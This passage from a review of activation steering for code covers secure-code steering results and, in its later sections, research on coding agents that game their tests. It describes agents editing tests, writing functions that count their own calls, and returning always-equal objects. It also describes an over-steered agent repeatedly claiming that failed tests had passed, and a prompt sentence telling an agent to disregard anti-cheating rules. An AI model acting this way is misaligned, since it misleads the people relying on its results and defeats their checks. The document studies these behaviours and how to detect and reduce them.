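| No check for an empty input | Add one | Partly, because the right result depends on the task |
| `<` where the task needs `<=` | Change the operator | No, because other tasks need the reverse |
| The wrong algorithm | Rewrite the function | No |

The best targets for steering are also the easiest for other tools to catch. A linter, which scans code for known bad patterns, can already find a default list shared between calls or a number compared with `is`, and it doesn't risk breaking the rest of the program. Karvonen expected steering to be most practical where no text search can tell success from failure. Missing checks for unusual inputs might be such a case, but the labelled examples that a steering vector needs are also harder to collect there.

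## Steering toward secure code that still works

Many security mistakes have much the same repair in program after program, which makes them promising targets for steering. But a program can pass its tests and still be open to attack. This function returns a report stored on a web server:

```python
def read_report(name):
    return open("reports/" + name).read()
```

For example, a function that reads files from a reports folder returns the right text for `may.txt` and would pass an ordinary test. But if a user asks for `../passwords.txt`, it leaves the folder (`..` means the folder above) and returns a file the user should never see. A function that always returned an empty string would be safe but useless. A fair measure therefore has to count only the programs that both work and resist attack.

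*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) cites early studies that found vulnerabilities in about 40% of the code models wrote for security-relevant tasks. Newer systems do better but still write vulnerable code. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) tested Claude Code, a coding agent running Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 model, five times on each of 48 tasks. When the prompt asked the agent to check that its code behaved as specified, 94.2% of the programs worked and 87.1% were secure. For six tasks, all five programs were insecure. Also asking for security raised the secure share to 91.2% but lowered the working share to 88.8%, so the share of programs that were both secure and working rose only from 86.7% to 87.9%.

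The steering experiments use much smaller models, and most of their tasks are short. The most detailed ones test DuoSteer, a method that Hao Yan and Ziyu Yao published in August 2026 in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*.

### Pairs for five weaknesses

Yan and Yao worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and five weaknesses in Python code, identified by their numbers in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard list of software weakness types.

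- CWE-022, path traversal: a user can reach files outside the intended folder, as in the example above.
- CWE-079, cross-site scripting: the program puts a user's text into a web page unchanged, so a script hidden in the text runs in other people's browsers.
- CWE-094, code injection: the program runs a user's text as code, for example with `eval`.
- CWE-295, improper certificate validation: the program skips the check that it is connected to the right server.
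- CWE-502, unsafe deserialization: the program loads data with a tool such as Python's `pickle`, which can run code hidden in the data.

For each task, the researchers sampled ten programs and labelled them with CodeQL, a tool that searches code for known weaknesses without running it. Pairing safe and vulnerable programs written for the same prompt gave 4,260 contrast pairs. Llama seldom produced some of the weaknesses, so the researchers made another 5,082 pairs by explicitly asking for vulnerable code. They didn't use this second set to compute the steering vectors, because the vectors might then have captured the request for insecure code instead of the insecurity itself.

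### Where security is readable and where it is controlled

Linear probes classified programs as safe or vulnerable with 71% to 87% accuracy, using the activations of a single layer. Yan and Yao also trained a probe on each of Llama's 1,024 attention heads to find out which parts of the model carry this information.

They then measured which heads affect the model's preference for safe code. They gave the model the two finished programs of a pair and computed L, the average log-probability per token, for each. The model's preference for the safe program is

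δ = L(safe program) − L(vulnerable program)

A head's effect is the change in δ when only that head's output is set to zero, averaged over many pairs. If δ falls, the head had been pushing the model toward safe code.

The two rankings of heads were almost unrelated. Their rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was between −0.072 and 0.023 for all five weaknesses. The head with the largest effect ranked between about 65th and 250th by probe accuracy. As with correctness, information that predicts security does not necessarily affect what the model writes. For example, a head that tracks which libraries a program has imported would detect `pickle` well without affecting whether the model writes it.

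The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Yan and Yao switched off only the 256 heads with the most accurate probes, and leaving out heads with less accurate probes tends to hide a correlation. For path traversal, no head's probe reached 65% accuracy, while for certificate validation 960 heads' probes did. In both cases, the ranking of the top 256 may be mostly noise. Switching off one head at a time also misses heads that can substitute for each other.

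A part of the model that controls whether it detects vulnerabilities may not control whether it writes them. *Dissecting the Black Box* (2026) halved a model's detection rate by removing 20 neurons from one layer, but it tested the model only on judging code, not on writing it.

Steering tests more directly whether these heads control security. Yan and Yao added a mean-difference vector for safety either at the heads with the best probes or at the heads that had the largest effects when switched off. Averaged over the five weaknesses, the share of vulnerable programs fell by about 9 percentage points when they steered the first group and 21 when they steered the second, so the second group does give more control over security.

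But the heads chosen by their effect also give more control over whether the program works. Steering them lowered the share of correct programs by 6 points on average, while steering the probe-chosen heads raised it by 6. Yan and Yao combine correctness and security in the score C(1 − V), where C is the share of correct programs and V the share of vulnerable ones. It averages 32.3% without steering and 42.2% with either choice of heads, because the extra security from choosing heads by their effect was offset by the loss of correct programs.

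### Adding a vector for correctness

DuoSteer adds a second vector to try to avoid this trade-off. To estimate it, Yan and Yao collected programs that CodeQL classified as safe, including some written under safety steering, and paired correct programs with incorrect ones, giving roughly 400 pairs per weakness. Since both programs in a pair are safe, their difference should reflect only correctness. Yan and Yao then switched off the heads again, this time to rank them by their effect on correctness.

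During generation, the output z of a head becomes

z' = z + α_s (v_safe / σ) + α_c (v_correct / σ)

The safety term applies only at the heads ranked highest for safety, and the correctness term only at those ranked highest for correctness. Each set usually had 32 or 64 heads. A few heads are in both sets and get both terms. Dividing by σ, the standard deviation of each number in the head's output, puts all heads on the same scale, so α_s = 2 is a push of about two standard deviations.

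Using separate vectors seems to matter. Yan and Yao also tried a single vector, taken from the contrast between programs that were both safe and correct and programs that were neither, and its joint score was lower than DuoSteer's on every weakness.

### Results by weakness

The test questions came from SecCodePLT, a benchmark for secure code. A program counted as vulnerable if CodeQL flagged it, and as correct if OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged that it completed the task, regardless of security. Each cell gives the percentage of vulnerable programs, then the percentage of correct ones. "Hints" means a prompt that lists pitfalls to avoid for the weakness being tested, and "fine-tuned" means a copy of Llama trained on safe and correct programs.

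| Weakness | Questions | No steering | Safety vector only | DuoSteer | Hints | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-022, path traversal | 70 | 32.9 / 72.9 | 27.1 / 54.3 | 30.0 / 61.4 | 21.4 / 51.4 | 25.7 / 52.9 |
| CWE-079, cross-site scripting | 51 | 54.9 / 90.2 | 17.6 / 78.4 | 3.9 / 82.3 | 15.7 / 86.3 | 70.6 / 72.5 |
| CWE-094, code injection | 51 | 51.0 / 25.5 | 33.3 / 9.8 | 37.2 / 27.5 | 25.5 / 13.7 | 47.1 / 2.0 |
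| CWE-295, certificate validation | 51 | 5.9 / 41.2 | 7.8 / 60.8 | 7.8 / 60.8 | 9.8 / 33.3 | 19.6 / 51.0 |
| CWE-502, unsafe deserialization | 51 | 64.7 / 58.8 | 19.6 / 54.9 | 0.0 / 94.1 | 11.8 / 15.7 | 23.5 / 45.1 |

For unsafe deserialization, DuoSteer eliminated all 33 vulnerable programs and raised the number of correct ones from 30 to 48 out of 51. It must therefore have repaired at least 18 of the 21 incorrect programs, a far higher correction rate than Tahimic and Cheng achieved with Gemma. For cross-site scripting, it reduced the number of vulnerable programs from 28 to 2, but the number of correct ones fell by four, a tradeoff many users would accept.

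DuoSteer did badly on path traversal, where it removed two vulnerable programs out of 23 and lost eight correct ones. For certificate validation, only three programs were vulnerable to begin with, so there was little to fix. Only correctness improved there, and the safety vector alone was enough to produce that gain.

The paper's abstract gives an average fall in vulnerability of 26.9 points, but the results in its table average 26.1. Counting the 1.9-point rise for certificate validation as a fall gives the higher figure. The average gain in correctness, 7.5 points, matches the table but comes almost entirely from CWE-502 and CWE-295.

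The differences between weaknesses roughly follow how uniform the repairs are. In 71% of the pairs for unsafe deserialization, the safe program replaces a dangerous function with a safe one, nearly always with the same kind of replacement. For path traversal, 64% of the pairs have no single clear type of repair. Code injection falls in between, because most of its repairs are also replacements but are more varied. This fits the idea that a fixed vector works best when most programs need the same change, but five weaknesses are too few to establish it, and Yan and Yao looked for the explanation after seeing the results.

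### How well the DuoSteer figures hold up

Yan and Yao chose the number of heads and the steering strengths on the test questions, separately for each weakness. To see how much this had raised the scores, they chose them again using 100 separate pairs per weakness. Steering still improved the joint score on four of the five weaknesses. The gain was unchanged for unsafe deserialization (73.3 points) and slightly smaller for cross-site scripting (35.2 instead of 38.4). It fell from 17.2 to 11.0 for certificate validation and almost disappeared for code injection, falling from 4.7 to 0.9. For path traversal, steering lowered the score by 6.9 points.

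The main figures also depend on greedy decoding. At a sampling temperature of 0.7, the joint score for unsafe deserialization was 39.6% with DuoSteer and 9.7% without. That is still a large improvement, but far below the 94.1% achieved with greedy decoding. Sampling reduced the cross-site scripting score much less, and it was 74.1% with DuoSteer and 26.1% without.

GPT-4.1 judged the steered code and also supplied the labels for the correctness vector, so steering could have taught Llama to write code that GPT-4.1 would mark correct even if it didn't work. One of the researchers checked 500 verdicts by hand and agreed with 467. SecCodePLT also has unit tests for three of the weaknesses. For unsafe deserialization, the pass rate on these tests was 62.7% without steering and 88.2% with it, a clear gain, though smaller than the one in the judge's verdicts. For cross-site scripting, the tests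 and the judge's verdicts showed the same 7.9-point loss. The results differed more for code injection, where 51.0% of the steered programs passed the tests but the judge marked only 27.5% correct, though both measures improved with steering. Path traversal and certificate validation have no tests, so their correctness figures come only from the judge.

No such independent check exists for security. CodeQL was used both to label the programs from which the safety vector was built and to grade the results, and a program it doesn't flag may still be vulnerable. If steering replaced a pattern that CodeQL recognises with an equally dangerous one that it doesn't, the score would still improve. Running real attacks against the steered programs would show whether they are more secure.

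A smaller flaw is that the joint score multiplies the averages for correctness and security, which assumes that correct programs are exactly as likely to be secure as incorrect ones. For cross-site scripting without steering, the score is 40.7%, but the true share of programs that were both correct and secure could be anywhere from 35.3% to 45.1%. An error of this size is far too small to explain the large gains, but it could explain the smaller ones.

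Yan and Yao don't report testing the correctness vector by itself, which is the missing experiment that would be most useful for the wider question of reliability. Many of the correctness pairs came from programs written under safety steering, so the vector may partly work by correcting errors that the safety vector introduces. That can't fully explain the gain for unsafe deserialization, where correctness rose far above its original level. But it is unknown whether the correctness vector alone would help a programmer who only wants working code.

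### Against hints and fine-tuning

The hints often made programs safer than DuoSteer did, but fewer of the programs worked. For unsafe deserialization, the hints cut the share of correct programs from 58.8% to 15.7%, even though the prompt also required working code. DuoSteer had the higher joint score on all five weaknesses. It still led when the settings were chosen on separate data, but by only 2 to 3 points on path traversal, cross-site scripting and code injection. Combining hints with DuoSteer did worse than DuoSteer alone on three weaknesses, perhaps because the steering strengths weren't readjusted for the longer prompt.

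Fine-tuning did even worse. Yan and Yao trained all of Llama's weights on 5,000 programs that were both safe and correct, and the rate of cross-site scripting rose from 54.9% to 70.6%. They tried only one training recipe, so the result is weak evidence of what training can do in general.

They repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, using new pairs from that model. The joint score rose on all five weaknesses, by 4.7 to 20.1 points, but only the gain for cross-site scripting was clearly larger than chance. The share of vulnerable programs fell from 27.5% to 2.0% for cross-site scripting and from 35.3% to 11.8% for unsafe deserialization. On path traversal, Qwen's programs, unlike Llama's, became slightly safer and more often correct, although a change of two vulnerable programs in 70 could easily be luck.

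### One vector for every weakness

DuoSteer needs new vectors, heads and strengths for each weakness, and someone has to know in advance which weakness is likely in the code for a given task. *Many Repairs, One Direction* (2026), which steers models toward safer use of cryptographic functions, notes it is still unclear how well such vectors transfer between weaknesses. A single vector for security in general would be much easier to use.

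Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues tried this in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (March 2026), calling their method SCS-Code. Their prompt shows the model a secure and an insecure version of the same Python program, marked (A) and (B), and asks it to choose one. They record the activation at the answer letter for each choice, and the steering vector is the difference between the two, averaged over 50 such prompts. The secure version is (A) about half the time, so the effect of the letter cancels out. They steer at the layer where adding the vector most often changes the model's choice, which was layer 12 or 13 in most models. They add the vector at every token of the prompt and the answer.

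The experiments covered six models with 7 to 16 billion parameters, tested on CodeGuard+, a set of 91 tasks in Python, C and C++ that covers 34 weaknesses. The benchmark's main score, secure-pass@1, is the share of programs that pass the task's tests without being flagged by either of two static analysers. The joint score does not count how many programs meet both conditions.

| Model | Pass@1, unsteered | Pass@1, steered | Secure-pass@1, unsteered | Secure-pass@1, steered |
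|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 52.9 | 53.1 | 33.0 | 34.9 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 75.9 | 78.8 | 49.7 | 52.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 73.2 | 76.5 | 44.2 | 48.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite (16B) | 80.3 | 84.4 | 52.8 | 60.3 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 68.1 | 65.7 | 42.1 | 48.2 |
| StarCoder2-7B | 73.0 | 72.9 | 45.5 | 46.4 |

Secure-pass@1 rose for every model, by 4 points on average, though StarCoder2's gain is within the noise. Only CodeLlama clearly produced fewer working programs as its code became more secure, and DeepSeek-Coder, which also specialises in code, had the largest gains of all. The table therefore hardly supports Wendlinger and colleagues' suggestion that general models can improve in both security and correctness, while models that specialise in code typically become more secure but write fewer working programs.

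Steering with five random vectors of the same length did not help. They gave Llama3.1 an average secure-pass@1 of 49.0%, slightly below the unsteered model's score. The direction is therefore related to security, even though it was derived from choosing between finished programs rather than writing them.

The gains are modest compared with DuoSteer's best results, and the average includes some types of vulnerability for which none of the code was secure. On the tasks about forged log entries (CWE-117), nearly all of the steered Llama3.1's programs worked, but none passed the analysers' checks. On the code injection tasks, seven in ten programs worked and none was secure.

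Stronger steering didn't help either. Tripling the strength slightly raised the share of Llama3.1's compiling programs that the analysers accepted, from 66.5% to 67.4%, but lowered secure-pass@1 from 52.9% to 48.4%, below its level without steering. The gap was more extreme with a simpler method, adding a comment at the top of the code that stressed security. StarCoder2's security rate was then 81.7%, but only 13.7% of its programs were both working and secure. The model often wrote only more comments.

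Static analysis is a weak test of security here too, but SCS-Code also has results from a stronger one. *MACGen* (2026) describes CWEval as a benchmark in which each task has one set of tests for what the program should do and another that tries to trigger the weakness. Across five programming languages, SCS-Code raised secure-pass@1, the share of programs that pass both, from 13.6% to 16.8% for Llama3.1, from 16.8% to 20.1% for DeepSeek-Coder, from 19.0% to 20.1% for CodeLlama and from 17.0% to 18.9% for Mistral. The vector came from Python alone, so some of its effect carries over to other languages. But about four out of five programs still failed at least one kind of test.

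Constrained decoding, which forces the model to use or avoid particular pieces of code, is a strong alternative to steering. On CodeGuard+ with Llama3.1, it reached a secure-pass@1 of 59.2%, compared with 52.9% for steering and 61.6% for the two combined. On CWEval, steering was slightly ahead (16.8% against 15.9%). The results may differ between the benchmarks because people write the constraints by hand for particular tasks, and the team behind CodeGuard+ also developed this constrained decoding method.

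### Changing the weights instead

In July 2026, Wang, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors*, applied the same arithmetic to a model's weights. They trained one copy of a model to prefer secure programs and another to prefer vulnerable ones, using 803 pairs. Each copy's weights minus the original weights give a task vector, written τ. The final model has the weights

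W = W_base + τ_secure − 1.5 τ_insecure

The training concentrates on the tokens where the secure and the vulnerable program differ. Training took 0.7 to 1.8 hours on a graphics processor for the six models, which had 1.3 to 7 billion parameters. The trained model runs at almost the same speed as the original.

On part of CodeGuard+, gains in secure-pass@1 ranged from 2.1 points for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B (66.1% to 68.2%) to 36.0 points for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B (60.0% to 96.0%). On weaknesses that were not in the training data, gains ranged from 2.0 to 39.1 points. These figures are much larger than SCS-Code's, but the two aren't directly comparable because the models differ and Wang and colleagues used few test tasks. The main result used only 17, so each task accounts for 5.9 points, and the test on unseen weaknesses used 12. They generated 100 programs per task, but at a temperature so low that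 many were probably near copies.

Still, the results suggest that Yan and Yao's fine-tuning was a weak baseline for judging DuoSteer. A fairer comparison would give both methods the same pairs and test them on the same tasks. The tasks should also be larger because, as *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) points out, developers increasingly use models through agents that read and edit whole projects.

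Activation steering has a practical advantage: users can turn it on only for risky tasks, or change its strength, without loading different weights. But reversing either kind of vector can make code less secure, so anyone who runs an open model has to trust whoever supplied the weights and the software around them.

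## Steering coding agents away from gaming their tests

In the experiments so far, a model wrote a program and the researchers ran the tests. A coding agent has more freedom. It is a language model that works in a loop, editing files, running commands and reading the results until it submits its work. It can usually see the tests, and often change them, so it can make them pass without doing the task. Suppose that the task is to recognise leap years and the tests check 2000, 2023 and 2024:

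```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year in (2000, 2024)
```

This function passes all three tests but is wrong for 1996. Researchers call such shortcuts reward hacking or cheating. They make pass@1 unreliable, because a steering vector that made an agent cheat more often would raise the agent's score.

### Tasks that only cheating can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures cheating with tests that an agent cannot pass honestly. A language model edited the tests of existing benchmarks until they contradicted the task description. In the "one-off" version, one expected answer is wrong. For example, a test might require `is_leap(2024)` to be false. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require both the right and the wrong answer. Agents are instructed to follow the description and not change the tests, so an honest agent should score zero. The benchmark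 has 103 tasks from LiveCodeBench and 349 from SWE-bench, whose tasks are fixes to real open-source projects with many files.

Some agents edited the tests, while others wrote functions that counted their own calls and changed their answer the second time, or returned an object that counts as equal to anything. GPT-5, the best performer among the 2025 models tested, cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks but 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, its cheating rate fell from 92% with a loose prompt to 1% with a prompt that told it to stop and explain any flawed test.

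### Subtracting a cheating direction

*Steering Away From Shortcuts*, a thesis from the University of California San Diego, tries to suppress cheating on the 103 LiveCodeBench tasks. It estimates a cheating direction by contrasting activations with and without cheating, then subtracts that direction from the residual stream. This worked well only when applied to several layers at once. One version steers only while the model reads the prompt, and the other also steers while it writes. The table gives the thesis's percentages, with the nearest whole number of tasks in brackets.

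| Steering | Cheated | Solved legitimately |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% (8) | 23.3% (24) |
| While reading the prompt | 3.8% (4) | 12.6% (13) |
| While reading and writing | 1.0% (1) | 13.5% (14) |

Steering prevented four to seven cheats but also lost 10 or 11 legitimate solutions. Contradictory tests are rare in ordinary work, so a programmer would probably notice the lost solutions far more often than the prevented cheats.

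With counts this small, the prompt-only result could be due to chance. Even if steering stopped four cheats and caused none, the coin-toss calculation used earlier for Gemma gives a p-value of 0.125, compared with 0.016 for seven cheats. The loss of solutions is better established. If prompt-only steering lost 16 solutions and gained 5, for example, the p-value would be 0.027.

Prompt-only steering cut both cheating and legitimate solutions by about half, as expected if it simply made the model worse at programming, since fooling a test also takes skill. Steering throughout cut cheating by seven-eighths and legitimate solutions by about two-fifths, and a loss of skill explains this less well. Steering with random vectors of the same length would show how much of either effect comes from general damage to the model.

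The thesis nevertheless concludes that steering during the prompt is sufficient, and suggests that whether the model cheats is mostly determined at that stage. On the tasks where the model was most likely to cheat, prompt-only steering eliminated cheating and gave a legitimate solve rate of 31.3%, while steering throughout left a cheating rate of 6.3% and gave a legitimate solve rate of 50%. These percentages are consistent with a subset of 16 tasks, so the difference may be only one cheat and three solutions. Across all 103 tasks, prompt-only steering left more cheating, with about four cases compared with one for steering throughout.

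Steering the prompt makes sense as a way to get a lasting effect, because it changes the intermediate results that the model stores while processing the prompt, and attention uses these for every later token. But the lasting effect doesn't show when the model decides to cheat, because changes to the stored results for the tests could also influence a choice it makes much later.

### Longer runs with a larger model

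*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) reports far better results with Qwen3.5-27B, a larger model than most in this field. The agent worked on conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks for up to 120 turns, and runs were roughly 80,000 tokens long. Another model labelled the sentences in which the agent planned to cheat or declined to. The steering direction v points from the declining sentences towards the cheating ones, and was derived from only 24 runs.

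They tried subtracting this direction at every reasoning token, and they also tried a gentler rule called capping. Like the rule Hedström and colleagues applied to predicted errors, capping acts only when the reading along v exceeds a threshold, and then lowers it to that threshold. They also trained a separate vector to make cheating sentences less likely and honest ones, such as a resolution to submit the best honest attempt, more likely. The table shows results in percent for 30 tasks, each run twice, with one setting for each steering method. The last column comes from the original, solvable versions of the tasks.

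| Method | Cheated | Submitted an honest attempt | Solved the original task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 27 | 60 | 75 |
| Subtract the direction | 0 | 78 | 77 |
| Cap the direction | 3 | 72 | 77 |
| Add the trained vector | 0 | 92 | 82 |
| Written rules in the prompt | 2 | 78 | 77 |

Cheating fell from 16 of 60 runs to two or fewer, with no clear loss of ability. The solve rate was higher with the trained vector, but only by four runs, which could easily be luck. Across all 20 steering settings, the solve rate ranged from 63% to 82%, so some settings may do harm.

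A page of written rules against cheating did about as well as steering. Meek and colleagues argue that prompts are more fragile, and found that adding one sentence telling the agent to disregard such rules removed most of the benefit. They didn't report running the same test on the steered agent, so we don't know whether steering would have been less affected.

The direction may also represent more than cheating. Meek and colleagues found that steering away from it also moves the activations toward those that occur just before the agent acts. Steering may therefore make the agent more likely to stop and submit a failing program. This is acceptable when the task is impossible, but it could be a drawback when one more attempt would have produced a working program.

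### Pressure that builds before a cheat

Agents often try honest fixes first and cheat after these fail, so researchers have looked for an internal state that builds up in between. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) examines such states in the company's own model, Claude. In one experiment, as The Decoder describes it, Claude had to sum a list of numbers faster than any honest solution could. The reading along a "desperate" direction rose after failed attempts. Claude then noticed that the test lists shared a mathematical property and used a shortcut that worked only for lists with that property. Steering toward "desperate" raised the rate of cheating, and steering toward "calm" lowered it.

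Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) extend this idea in *Breaking Bad* to agents working in a real repository. Theirs appears to be the only published trial of activation steering at that scale. They had models write 1,774 short stories about everyday tasks, from tuning a piano to fixing a memory leak, in which the work was going well or badly. None involved cheating. The mean difference in activations between the two kinds of story gave a direction they call "task badness".

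They then ran Qwen3.6-27B on conflicting SWE-bench tasks from astropy, a Python library for astronomy. In runs that ended in cheating, the reading along the direction rose from 3.8% to 6.1% of the activation's length over the ten turns before the agent first edited a test. After the cheat, it fell to about the level seen on solvable tasks. In runs without cheating, the reading barely rose.

On one task where the unsteered agent cheated 97% of the time, subtracting the direction, scaled to a quarter of the activation's length, cut the cheating rate to 39%. A random direction of the same size had no effect, and the desperation direction cut the rate only to 64%. The steered agent still identified the contradiction between the tests, but tried legitimate fixes for longer. In runs where the agent cheated, it first edited a test at a median of turn 45 without steering and turn 62 with it. On another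 task, adding the direction raised the cheating rate from 41% to 87%.

The evidence from other models is mixed. In Gemma-4-31B, steering cut cheating on one astropy task from 42% to 20%, but it had no clear effect on a business-writing task where the rules didn't plainly forbid copying. GPT-OSS-20B was given competition problems and a function that returned the answer, which it was forbidden to use. Subtracting the task badness direction reduced its use of the function from 18.7% of runs to 4.0%, but one of two random directions reduced it to 0.7%. That random direction made the model reason for much longer and solve more problems honestly. A drop in cheating is therefore weak evidence about what a direction represents unless several random directions fail to produce the same drop.

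### Predicting the next risky step

If pressure builds over several turns, a monitor might detect it in time to switch steering on. In Qwen, the monitor's reading alone is not enough, because 73% of runs without cheating reached the level at which cheating occurred in other runs. The rise in the reading within a run better distinguished runs with cheating from those without, with an AUROC of 0.77.

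Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, built a monitor that predicts whether an agent's next action will be risky. At each step, it combines how much the activations resemble those of a model trained to cheat, how uncertain the model is about its next token, and circumstances such as the previous action. They tested it mainly in a text game about household tasks, with added options to choose an easier grader or falsely claim success. They also tested it in a simulated shop, but not on coding tasks.

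Activations alone were useful for predicting deliberate exploits. Flagging the 20% of steps with the highest scores caught 68% of the steps that came just before an exploit. But exploits followed only 184 of 7,322 steps, so about 11 in 12 flags would be false alarms. For bad actions in general, including plain mistakes, flagging the same share of steps caught 20% using activations alone, which is no better than flagging at random, and 31% using the full set of signals.

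A high reading also didn't always lead to cheating. A Qwen model trained entirely on examples of cheating had the highest average reading but chose the easier grader at only 1% of steps, compared with 22.5% for a model trained on an even mixture of cheating and ordinary examples.

Wilhelm and Kao then subtracted the cheating direction to test whether it influences the agent's actions or merely accompanies them. Exploits became less frequent in some of the models trained on mixtures, so the direction has some influence. But the effect varied between models, and switching steering on only at high readings didn't work consistently. They therefore call steering "an intervention probe rather than a complete mitigation".

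### What long runs add

Steering has more chances to cause mistakes in a long agent run than in a short function, which has perhaps a hundred tokens compared with 80,000 in one of Meek and colleagues' runs. If steering caused a serious mistake once every 100,000 tokens on average, it would affect about one short function in a thousand but 55% of runs that long. Capping should reduce this risk because it leaves the activations at many tokens unchanged. The agent can also correct some mistakes, since it sees the test results and can try again.

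The context also changes during a run as it fills with new files, error messages and the agent's own mistakes. A steering strength that suits the first turn may be wrong after 20 failed attempts. The thesis's prompt-only steering might also weaken as new text accumulates, though nobody seems to have tested this in runs as long as those of Meek and colleagues.

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues found a more serious danger when they increased the steering strength on the astropy task. The second column gives the share of runs with cheating. The third column gives the share of replies to a rejected submission in which the agent pointed out the contradictory tests, counting only runs without cheating.

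| Strength, as a share of activation length | Cheated | Pointed out the contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 39% | 99% |
| −0.375 | 10% | 54% |
| −0.5 | 0% | 10% |

At the highest strength the agent stopped cheating, apparently because it could no longer tell that it was failing. In 13 of 20 runs it repeatedly reported that its test had passed, even right after reading output showing that the test had failed. An agent in this state can't correct its own mistakes, and its reports would mislead anyone who relied on them.

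An ordinary ability check did not reveal the problem. The agent solved the original version of the task in all 20 runs at the same steering strength, because treating the test as passed does no harm when the program is correct. That task was also too easy to show any improvement, so it remains unknown whether steering can make agents produce correct code more often when they work on a whole repository.

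## What steering has to beat, and how to test whether it does

Programmers already have several ways to reduce errors in AI-generated code without changing the model's activations. Steering is worth using only if it reduces errors further or achieves the same reduction with fewer resources.

| Remedy | What it needs | Extra cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Better prompt | Knowing what to ask for | A few more tokens to read |
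| Running tests and trying again | Tests that catch the error | One more program per detected failure |
| Ranking several samples | A score that tracks correctness | One program per sample |
| Repair from error messages | A program that can run, and a model that can use the message | One longer request per repair |
| Fine-tuning or reinforcement learning | Training tasks, usually with tests, and graphics processors | None after training |
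| Newer model | Access to it | The difference in price |
| Steering | Access to the activations, and labelled programs | Almost none |

The last row contains the argument for steering. Adding a vector takes so little computing that even a small net gain would be worthwhile. But users of closed models can't steer them, and for those users a newer model is often the simplest remedy. In the tests by Bouchard and colleagues, Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-4o-mini differed by 40 points on Python.

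Two of the other remedies look weak for small models. Ribeiro and Devanbu found that ranking samples with a correctness direction barely improved on generating a single program at low temperature. Repair from error messages depends on the model's ability to diagnose its own mistake, which Qwen3-4B seldom did on competition problems.

Training is a more serious competitor to steering. In reinforcement learning, the model writes programs, a reward function scores them (mostly by running tests), and each training step makes high-scoring programs more likely. *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards* (2026) applied this to Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, the smaller of the two models in the positive steering result, and raised its MBPP+ score by 14.3 percentage points, from 41.3% to 55.6%. Steering reportedly improved the same model's score on the same benchmark by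 up to 15.6%. That would match the gain from training if it means percentage points, but a relative gain of 15.6% would be only about 6 points from a similar starting score.

Training does cost far more. *ReCode* (2025), another reinforcement learning project for code, used eight A800 graphics processors for 1,600 training steps.

### A second attempt with a test

Tahimic and Cheng's experiment on Gemma is useful for comparing steering with trying again, because the prompts contained the three tests used to grade the answer, so anyone using the model could have run them. Without steering, 116 of the 388 programs passed and 272 failed. Steering repaired about 11 of the failing programs and broke about 17 of the passing ones.

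Suppose instead that the programmer runs the tests and asks for a second program whenever the first one fails. The second program has to be sampled randomly, since greedy decoding would produce the same program again. Programs that pass are kept, so the result depends only on how often a second attempt succeeds after a failure.

Tahimic and Cheng didn't measure this rate for Gemma. Removing their control feature, which was unrelated to correctness, repaired 5.5% of the failing programs, a cautious guess at how many a random disturbance can repair. In *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) ran three coding agents twice on the same repository tasks. Their figures imply that the second run solved roughly 11% to 12% of the tasks that the first had failed.

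| Approach | Programs that pass | Programs written |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 116 | 388 |
| One attempt, steered | 110 | 388 |
| Tests, then a steered second attempt | 127 | 660 |
| Tests, then an ordinary second attempt (5.5% succeed) | 131 | 660 |
| Tests, then an ordinary second attempt (11% succeed) | 146 | 660 |

Even on the cautious guess, an ordinary second attempt does better than steering. It requires generating 70% more programs, but that takes very little compute for short functions on a small model.

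The third row assumes that the steered retry uses greedy decoding, as in the original experiment. When a test is available, only code that fails it is retried with steering, so steering can't break working code and the corruption rate no longer matters. Steering is then better only if a steered second attempt repairs more failures than an ordinary one. Gemma's steering, with a correction rate of 4.04%, probably doesn't, but a method with the rate implied by the hardware-code results, at least 18%, might.

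Weaker tests change the arithmetic less than one might expect. If the tests catch a share d of the failures and a second attempt succeeds at rate r, retrying repairs a share dr of all failures. At r = 11%, the tests need to catch only 37% of failures to match the 4.04% that steering repaired. At r = 5.5%, they need to catch 73%. (This assumes that the tests never reject a correct program.)

In some settings there is no usable test:

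- An editor suggests the next few lines while the programmer types, and the unfinished file can't run.
- The code needs a live database, a payment system or a machine that nobody wants to experiment on.
- The failure is a security hole, and the ordinary tests pass.
- Nobody has written down what the program should do, so a model that writes its own tests may build the same misreading into both.

These are the cases where steering has the most room, because retrying and repair drop out and only prompts, training and newer models remain.

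### Steering against prompting

The standard comparison between steering and prompting is *AxBench*, which doesn't involve code. It asks a model to bring a given concept into its answer, for example to mention baseball while writing a poem. A judge model rates each answer from 0 to 2 on whether the concept appears, whether the answer follows the original instruction, and whether it is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings a, b and c:

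score = 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a zero for any of the three makes the score zero. A vector that forces the concept in but makes everything else worse therefore scores lower.

*Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) lists scores for two Gemma-2 models on 500 concepts each, including scores for the method it proposes. LoRA, in the second row, is a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only small matrices added to the weights.

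| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| Mean-difference vector | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| SAE feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |
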